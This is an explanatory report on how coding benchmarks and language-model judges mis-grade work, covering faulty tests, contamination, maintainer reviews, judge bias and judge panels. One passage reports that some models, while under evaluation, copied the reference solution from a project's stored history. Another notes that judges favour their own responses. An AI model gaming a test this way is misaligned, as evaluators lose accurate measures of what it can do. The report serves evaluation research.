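The published choices also show where a reviewer would have accepted more than one answer. In a sentence about cancer research that mentions "fundamental insights", one reviewer took "fundamental" to mean "basic", another chose "far-reaching", and the third selected both, writing that "both senses fit perfectly". There was no majority under the voting rule, so the item was removed from the benchmark. If the choices are treated as response sets instead, two of the three reviewers accepted each sense, and a model could reasonably receive credit for either answer. Such rescoring is possible only for the 363 reviewed items, about 7% of the original set. The other 4,554 items each have one inherited label, and lexEN doesn't record whether experts would dispute it.

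## Coding benchmarks: when the tests and the reviewers disagree

Coding benchmarks run tests that code either passes or fails, but experienced programmers who read the code often disagree with the result. People usually wrote these tests for another purpose. Audits of two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, have found correct code that failed and broken code that passed.

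### How hidden tests grade a patch

Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Typically, somebody reported a problem (an *issue*), and a developer proposed a code change to fix it (a *pull request*) along with new tests. The project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, then accepted (*merged*) the change. In both benchmarks, an AI agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own code change (a *patch*) without seeing the developer's solution or the tests.

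OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that grade each patch. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both groups.

The test suite acts as the reference answer, but the developers wrote most of the tests to confirm one particular fix. They had no reason to check whether the tests would accept every other correct fix or reject every wrong one. This leads to four common faults.

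An *overly strict test* requires a detail that a correct solution doesn't need, which lowers scores. In one task, users of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, want its diagrams to show the types of a program's variables. The developer's solution happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the function, so a solution that works without it fails.

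An *underspecified prompt*, which leaves out something that the tests check, also lowers scores. For example, a developer working on SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with one function in a single pull request. The task describes only one of them, that the function sometimes misses the solution zero, but the tests cover all three.

A *misleading prompt* contradicts the tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task about the layout of a table of contents, the examples in the prompt begin with one space, but the tests require two. An agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail, so this fault also lowers scores.

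A *low-coverage test* fails to check part of the required behaviour, which raises scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about how Django, a web framework, hands a password to a database program. The password has to be text, and the developer's fix converts it to text first. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 AI-written patches without the conversion passed. It is debatable whether those patches are wrong. As the paper summarises it, the issue doesn't mention passwords in any other form, so a programmer could argue that a test for them is too strict.

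### Screening by three reviewers

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many such faults. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of its tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

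OpenAI removed a task if even one reviewer objected to it, accepting that this would discard some sound tasks in order to get a cleaner benchmark. But a faulty task still stays in if all three reviewers miss the fault. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and each reviewer independently notices 60% of the faults and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound tasks. About 38 faulty tasks and 343 sound ones remain, so 10% of the finished benchmark is faulty. If each reviewer notices only 40% of the faults, 27% is faulty. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects, so they could easily have missed subtle faults. Epoch AI was still confident, mainly because of this screening, that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed.

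### The audit of 138 hard problems

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests were too strict, in 26 the tests checked functions that the problem description left out, and 7 had other faults.

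The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked these problems after o3 had trouble with them, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, and any faults among them would raise it. Those faults are especially likely to include low-coverage tests, because a test that lets broken code through makes a task easier to pass.

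OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model, but later models have passed most of them. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, Claude Opus 5 solved about 484 of the 500 problems, including at least 90% at every level of difficulty. Even if all 16 of its failures were among the 82 faulty problems, it passed at least 66 of them.

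One likely reason is *contamination*, meaning that a model saw the problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. An overly strict test therefore mainly penalises models that don't remember the project's later code, and a comparison between models partly measures what was in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

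### Strict and weak tests in the same benchmark

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged the task if both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The thirty best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

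The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the test requirements that the description didn't support. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals weren't too strict, so they also required Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so some of the 61% may also be wrong. If all of the 61% were right, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

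Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, broken code that passes the tests. Their system used a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The system then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to catch them. The thirty leading submissions had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

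Other studies found that a smaller share of passing patches were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one manual review that found 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong and another study that found an average of 7.8% across three systems. The strengthened tests may also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks with new tests tied to the developer's solution. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but any they missed would inflate the 19.8%.

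Undeserved passes and undeserved failures partly cancel out. In Yu and colleagues' data, the average submission passes 368 of the 500 tasks, a score of 73.6%, but about 73 of those passes are undeserved. If overly strict tests also wrongly fail it on 45 tasks, as Aggarwal and Hu estimate, its true total is 368 − 73 + 45 = 340, or 68.0%. The score is then off by only 5.6 points, although 118 of the 500 marks are wrong. Both estimates are probably too high, and the two studies may not have used exactly the same thirty submissions. Even when the average score is roughly correct, wrong marks can change the order of closely matched systems. In Aggarwal and Hu's calculation, 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank.

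### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI's February post recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed this benchmark at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, to avoid many of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. For each task, people listed the requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests expect. They also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial training data.

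In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that these measures had not been enough. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

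The fault categories from the two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases. Some of this overlap may be due to chance, because the engineers could give a task several labels. Someone who picked two of the four categories at random would match a single label from the other review half the time.

The two reviews may agree less on which tasks are broken than their totals suggest. They judged 200 and 249 of the 286 flagged tasks to be broken, so they must share between 163 and 200 broken tasks and disagree on between 49 and 123. Even with 49 disagreements, Cohen's kappa would be only 0.51. The engineers could also consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have brought the two reviews closer. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

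Other automated audits reached similar totals. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of the public tasks, but they had no tasks from this benchmark that were known to be sound, so they couldn't measure its false alarm rate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept only 461 of the 731 tasks after a quality check for reliable tests, compared with 110 of 113 from a newer benchmark called DeepSWE. These audits used different criteria, so they may have flagged different tasks despite their similar totals.

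### How models pass broken tasks

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed the other 75, or about a third of them. The minimum depends on whose count of broken tasks is right:

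| Count of broken tasks | Broken tasks | Fewest that the model passed | Share of broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| OpenAI's estimate of 30% | 219 | 75 | 34% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 105 | 42% |

These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it failed about 51 sound tasks and passed 126 of the 219 broken ones, or 58%. The minimum rises with the score. Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, reported by its developer, Anthropic. At that score, the model would have passed at least 145 of the broken tasks. A score below 70% doesn't show that a model passed any broken tasks, because all of them could be among its failures. The top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, where Scale runs the models itself, is 61.5%.

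Low-coverage tests are the simplest explanation for the passes, but don't seem common enough to explain them all. The agent-assisted review found low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 of its 56 passes unexplained. The engineers put the figure at 9.4%, or about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 of their 105 passes unexplained. On these tasks, the tests or the prompt should have made a correct solution fail.

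An agent that knows the developer's solution can pass such a task, however strict the test, because the developer wrote the test to fit that solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models, while being evaluated, had copied the solution from the project's stored history.

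Evidence of memorisation is weaker for SWE-Bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. Scale found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks but 17.8% on tasks from private company code, which models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. But the private tasks may be harder, and both models are much older than those that score around 80%.

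Models may also guess what the tests require. A strong programmer who has studied a project can often predict how its developers would name a function or word an error message. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine and that nearly all the top submissions passed. In each, the tests accepted only one choice where the description left several open, such as the order of a list, and the agents had generally made that choice. Finally, some of the tasks that reviewers called broken may be acceptable. Each of these explanations probably accounts for some of the passes, but OpenAI's published totals aren't enough to tell how many each explains.

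According to Morph, Scale released a second version of the benchmark in September 2026 with 642 validated public tasks instead of the original 731, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

A project may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would merge each one or request changes.

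The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, and a project's standards can change over time. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready, so the rejections were often over small matters.

On average, the models' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower when METR counted only the patches that maintainers would merge. METR then adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing their acceptance rates by 68%, the rate for human patches. This narrowed the gap to 24.2 points, though the meaning of the adjusted figure depends on why the maintainers rejected human patches. The two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% by the tests, 23% by the maintainers' decisions and 33% after the adjustment.

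The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. This blinding was imperfect, because they might have recognised code already in their project or guessed from the style. They did not have their usual automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient on the AI patches than a real one would be.

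The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this with 31 failed patches on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest a much higher rate. If every patch that passed their loosened tests was correct, about a third of all failures in their thirty submissions were correct patches. METR's sample was small and not random, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The standards also differ, since a correct patch can still be too untidy to merge. If the tests did reject many patches that maintainers would have merged, the real gap is smaller than METR reported.

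The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the effect of a strict reviewer can't be separated from that of a demanding project. The main analysis also can't directly measure how often maintainers agreed, because no two of them reviewed the same patch.

At most part of the gap is grading error. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Sometimes the reason was that the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they disagreed with the tests about whether it worked. Other times it was code quality, such as poor style or failure to follow the project's conventions. The tests weren't meant to measure code quality, so both the pass and the rejection can be correct.

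METR concludes only that benchmark scores can make agents look more useful than they are if people read them as the share of real problems solved. It does not claim that the models cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the newest of which is now more than a year old, and METR warns that later models might give different results. Its evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores was weak and nearly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best when released.

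Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standards into the grading. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped write the criteria for FrontierCode's 150 tasks, including the faults that would make them reject a patch outright. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours of work per task and says the benchmark wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, made both the benchmark and the comparison.

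## Language models as graders

Automated checks such as running code against tests or comparing two numbers can't grade a legal memo or an explanation of an accounting rule. Benchmark makers who can't pay experts to read every response use an LLM judge instead, and the judge's mistakes become part of the score.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge that marks against a reference receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, often with a short explanation. For example, *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the height of a cone-shaped flask. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6, and a model answered (3 + √93)/6. The judge has to recognize that the two expressions are equal, but it doesn't have to solve the problem.

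A judge that marks against a rubric applies one criterion at a time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. One of each paper's original authors helped write a rubric that splits the task into smaller and smaller requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level across all the papers. For each of these, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric, the requirement and the most relevant files from the agent's work, and returns 1 or 0. A program then combines the marks by weight. If a section has three requirements weighted 3, 2 and 1, and the agent meets the first and last, the section scores 4/6, or 67%. Grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, while using the judge costs about $66.

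In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two responses, and picks the better one or declares a tie. To counter position bias, evaluators often ask again with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdict changes. A win means only that one response is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

### Two judges marking the same mathematics

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems with its own low-cost judge, Omni-Judge. Ballon and colleagues first cleaned the problems to make Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against a reference answer. The tagged problems, some of which have more than one tag, include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that originally came with an image, 54 that ask for an estimate and 25 that could not be fixed, such as duplicates. Ballon and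 colleagues did not systematically check the reference answers.

The tagged problems show how badly a judge can grade when a problem doesn't suit the grading method. On 28 of the 61 image problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the missing figure. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong, and a second judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong. Another problem awards points for a close estimate. GPT-5 answered 143,498, and the true count is 130,348. The contest's formula gives that answer 18.4 of 25 points, but Omni-Judge gave it none.

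Ballon and colleagues then had both judges mark five models' answers to the 4,181 untagged problems:

| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

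Gemini led Kimi by 3.1 points under one judge and trailed it by 3.6 under the other. The judges differed most on hard problems. On the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. In 14 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty. In 84 of the other cases, one judge was clearly wrong, and Omni-Judge was the one at fault in 81 of those (96.4%). Its errors were usually about whether two answers were equivalent, as in the flask example.

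This figure covers only the answers on which the two judges disagreed. They agreed on 3,843 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 92%. If the 100 cases are typical of the disputed answers, Omni-Judge mismarked about 290 of them, or 7% of all answers, and GPT-5 mini mismarked about 40, or 1%. Any answers that both judges mismarked would add to both counts.

GPT-5's score hardly changes between the judges because their disagreements nearly cancel out. The two scores differ by about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. For Gemini's answers, Omni-Judge's extra rejections outnumbered its extra acceptances by about 270.

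The audit is less conclusive about the ranking, because the mathematicians didn't examine Gemini's answers, where the judges differed most. GPT-5 mini also comes from the same company as GPT-5, and the mathematicians consulted on difficult cases with a group of language models that included GPT-5. But many of Omni-Judge's errors are easy to confirm by hand, and it probably makes similar errors on other models' answers.

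Even a better judge can mark a correct answer wrong when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions. For example, 9 and 2 work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to trust the reference and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because it mistook the two answers for equivalent.

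### Marking questions the judge can't answer

Judges rely most on the reference when they couldn't have answered the question themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 160 new questions from finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the references for the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or badly reasoned, so the researchers rewrote them.

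Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 responses three times. The researchers set aside the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so for every question it was known whether the judge had answered it correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human markers, for responses marked one at a time:

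| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

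Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, so comparisons are safest within a row, where the responses are the same. On questions that GPT-4o had failed, its agreement with people was close to chance without a reference answer and rose to a kappa of 0.81 with an expert's answer. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answer as the reference didn't help.

Krumdick and colleagues also compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o could answer, combining the results of all five judges:

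| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with human markers |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A language model can write the references, as long as somebody checks them. A plausible but wrong reference does more harm than having none, because it can lead judges to reject correct responses. In some cases, though, the judge detected the error and graded the response correctly. An exact-match program can't do this, so the harm from a wrong reference depends partly on the judge.

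These figures may somewhat overstate the advantage of expert references. The human markers were given the same references and told to treat them as correct, so the judge and the markers were partly following the same text. GPT-4o's confirmed answers also did well, which suggests that this overlap is not the main explanation.

These judges are now old, and a current model could answer many of the questions. But the same problem recurs with each new benchmark made up of questions the best models fail, because its judge probably can't answer them either. Such benchmarks also tend to contain wrong reference answers.

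Krumdick and colleagues found that judge models were more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. An expert's reference reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

### When close agreement still gives the wrong score

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested eleven language models and two simple matching programs as judges of short answers to trivia questions. The judges marked nine models' answers to 400 questions. People found the task easy. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, and their chance-corrected agreement with it (Scott's pi) was 0.96.

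The best three judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reached an agreement of 0.87 or 0.88, which many researchers would call excellent. Their scores still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. This can happen because agreement doesn't measure whether a judge's mistakes cancel out or all push the score in the same direction.

The graders ranked models more accurately than they scored them. One of the simple programs accepts any response that contains a reference answer. Its Scott's pi was only about 0.64, but it ranked the nine models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, because its errors affected them all to a similar degree. Omni-Judge's ranking differed because its errors affected some models heavily and others hardly at all. Evaluators can correct a judge's bias with a calibration set, but if the bias varies by model, they need human marks for each model.

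### Judges that contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three judges the same material three times, with identical prompts and settings. In one task the judge decided whether a summary was faithful to a news article, and in another it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. They measured each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha:

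| Judge | Faithful summaries | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the conversations. People found the task hard too. Agreement between two human raters was 0.478 (alpha), and agreement between Qwen and a human was almost as high, at 0.426. The human raters did not repeat their work, so whether they would have given the same verdicts again is unknown.

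The obvious remedy is to set the judge's temperature to zero, but Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak because, on the summaries, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. All three judges had openly available weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

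More recent judges can be very consistent, at least when they follow a detailed rubric. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each scored 996 science answers three times on five criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98. But when the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail, kappa with the official labels was only 0.49 to 0.59. DeepSeek repeated its exact score about twice as often as GPT, yet it was no closer to the official labels. Either the judges consistently misread the pass mark in the same way or some of the labels were wrong, and repeating the runs can't show which.

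### Experts and judges on professional work

For professional tasks, a judge's agreement with experts means little without knowing how well the experts agree with one another. The published figures look similar but measure different things:

| Benchmark | Measure | Between experts | Between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement on which work is better, with half credit for a near miss | 70.8% | 65.7% |
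| HealthBench | Macro F1 on whether a response meets a criterion | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| JHealthBench-L | Balanced F1 on whether a response meets a criterion | 0.756 | 0.851, against final labels |
| PaperBench | F1 on whether a requirement is met | – | 0.83, against one set of human marks |

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. Experts in the occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The agreement between two graders is

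*1 − |H₁ − H₂|*

averaged over the samples. If one expert prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, they get half credit. On this measure, a grader that always declared a tie would agree with anybody at least 50% of the time. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at about 50%, and the difference between 65.7% and 70.8% is larger than it looks. Patwardhan and colleagues considered Krippendorff's alpha less applicable because the scores are ordered, but alpha has a version for ordered scores and would have corrected for chance.

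GDPval's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by strong OpenAI models. This may be another case of judges favouring their own responses. OpenAI recommends the grader only as a cheaper stand-in for experts. The experts also agreed with each other most often on work by weak models, which is easier to tell from a professional's, so their 70.8% agreement rate may not hold for newer models.

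HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. To check its grading, two to five physicians judged whether a response met a given criterion, such as advising the user to seek emergency care. *Macro F1* is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each score is twice the number of criteria on which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. Suppose two graders each mark 60 of 100 criteria as met, and they agree on 45 "met" verdicts and 25 "not met" verdicts, or 70% of the criteria. The two scores are 90/120 = 0.75 and 50/80 = 0.625, so the macro F1 is 0.69.

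*MeditronFO* (2026) reports the HealthBench figures in the table, with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as the judge. The judge agreed with a physician slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. It may just give the majority view more often, so the higher agreement doesn't show that it is a better doctor. Its scores also aren't interchangeable with another judge's. OpenAI had published scores for one model using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Gemma's scores for the same model were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 higher on its hard questions and 6.4 lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on. The researchers therefore compare models only when the same judge has graded them.

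In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, is probably about as accurate as one physician. Its agreement with the final labels was 0.851, while two physicians' agreement with each other was 0.756. If each physician matched the final labels 86% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other on about 76% of the criteria. On 52 conversations shared with the original HealthBench, judges working in English reached 0.667 to 0.674 against the original physicians, who reached 0.728 with one another.

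PaperBench also takes the human marks as correct when it scores its judge at 0.83, so that figure can't be compared with agreement between experts. Random marking would score 0.49. Starace and colleagues call the judge a reasonable substitute for a person but say it is less accurate than an expert.

### Testing whether a judge can replace people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a direct test of whether a judge represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of its own members does. Evaluators can use it to decide whether a judge is good enough, since there is no fixed level of agreement that settles this. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

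Suppose three doctors and a judge mark 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The evaluator sets the first doctor aside and checks, for each response, whether the judge or that doctor agrees more with the other two. They do equally well on 70 responses, the judge does better on 12 and the doctor on 18. Equal results count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 82% of the responses and the doctor on 88%. The judge beats this doctor if a statistical test supports the claim that

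*ρ(judge) > ρ(doctor) − ε*

where ρ is the share on which each is at least as good, and ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

The judge scores 6 points below the doctor, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the allowance is 20 points, the judge is within it by 14 points, more than 2.5 standard errors, so it wins the comparison. If the allowance is 10 points, the margin is only 4 points and the result is not significant. The evaluator repeats the comparison for the other two doctors, with a stricter threshold to account for the multiple tests. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half of the annotators, here two of the three.

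Six language models took the test on ten datasets. With plain instructions, none passed the test for comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries, while nearly all passed it on four other datasets. When the prompt included four worked examples, some models passed for rating summaries. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test for questions about colour, but these models did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was symmetrical.

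The allowance is the weakest part of the test. It is largest for experts because they cost the most, but mistakes often matter most in expert work. With enough items, a judge could do worse than an expert on 25% of them and better on only 10%, and still win the comparison. A judge that passes is therefore good value, but it may still be noticeably less accurate than the person it replaces. The test also gives a perfect result to a judge that always predicts the majority view, so it can't detect a mistake that most annotators share. Like other comparisons with a single rating per person, it may also favour the wrong judge when several ratings are defensible.

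The original test works best when the same people annotate all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human marks for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments with real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the outcome depended mainly on the task.

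### Panels of judges

A majority vote of several judges should be more reliable than a single judge. If the judges are right more often than not and make independent mistakes, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, is the main argument for using panels of models from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption of independence. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into a number of effective votes:

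*n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first of three datasets, φ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges alone gave 1.96. An unlimited number of similar judges would give only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panels were also no better than the best single judge:

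| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

If the nine judges on MNLI had made independent mistakes, the panel would have been correct about 94% of the time. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' mistakes were correlated.

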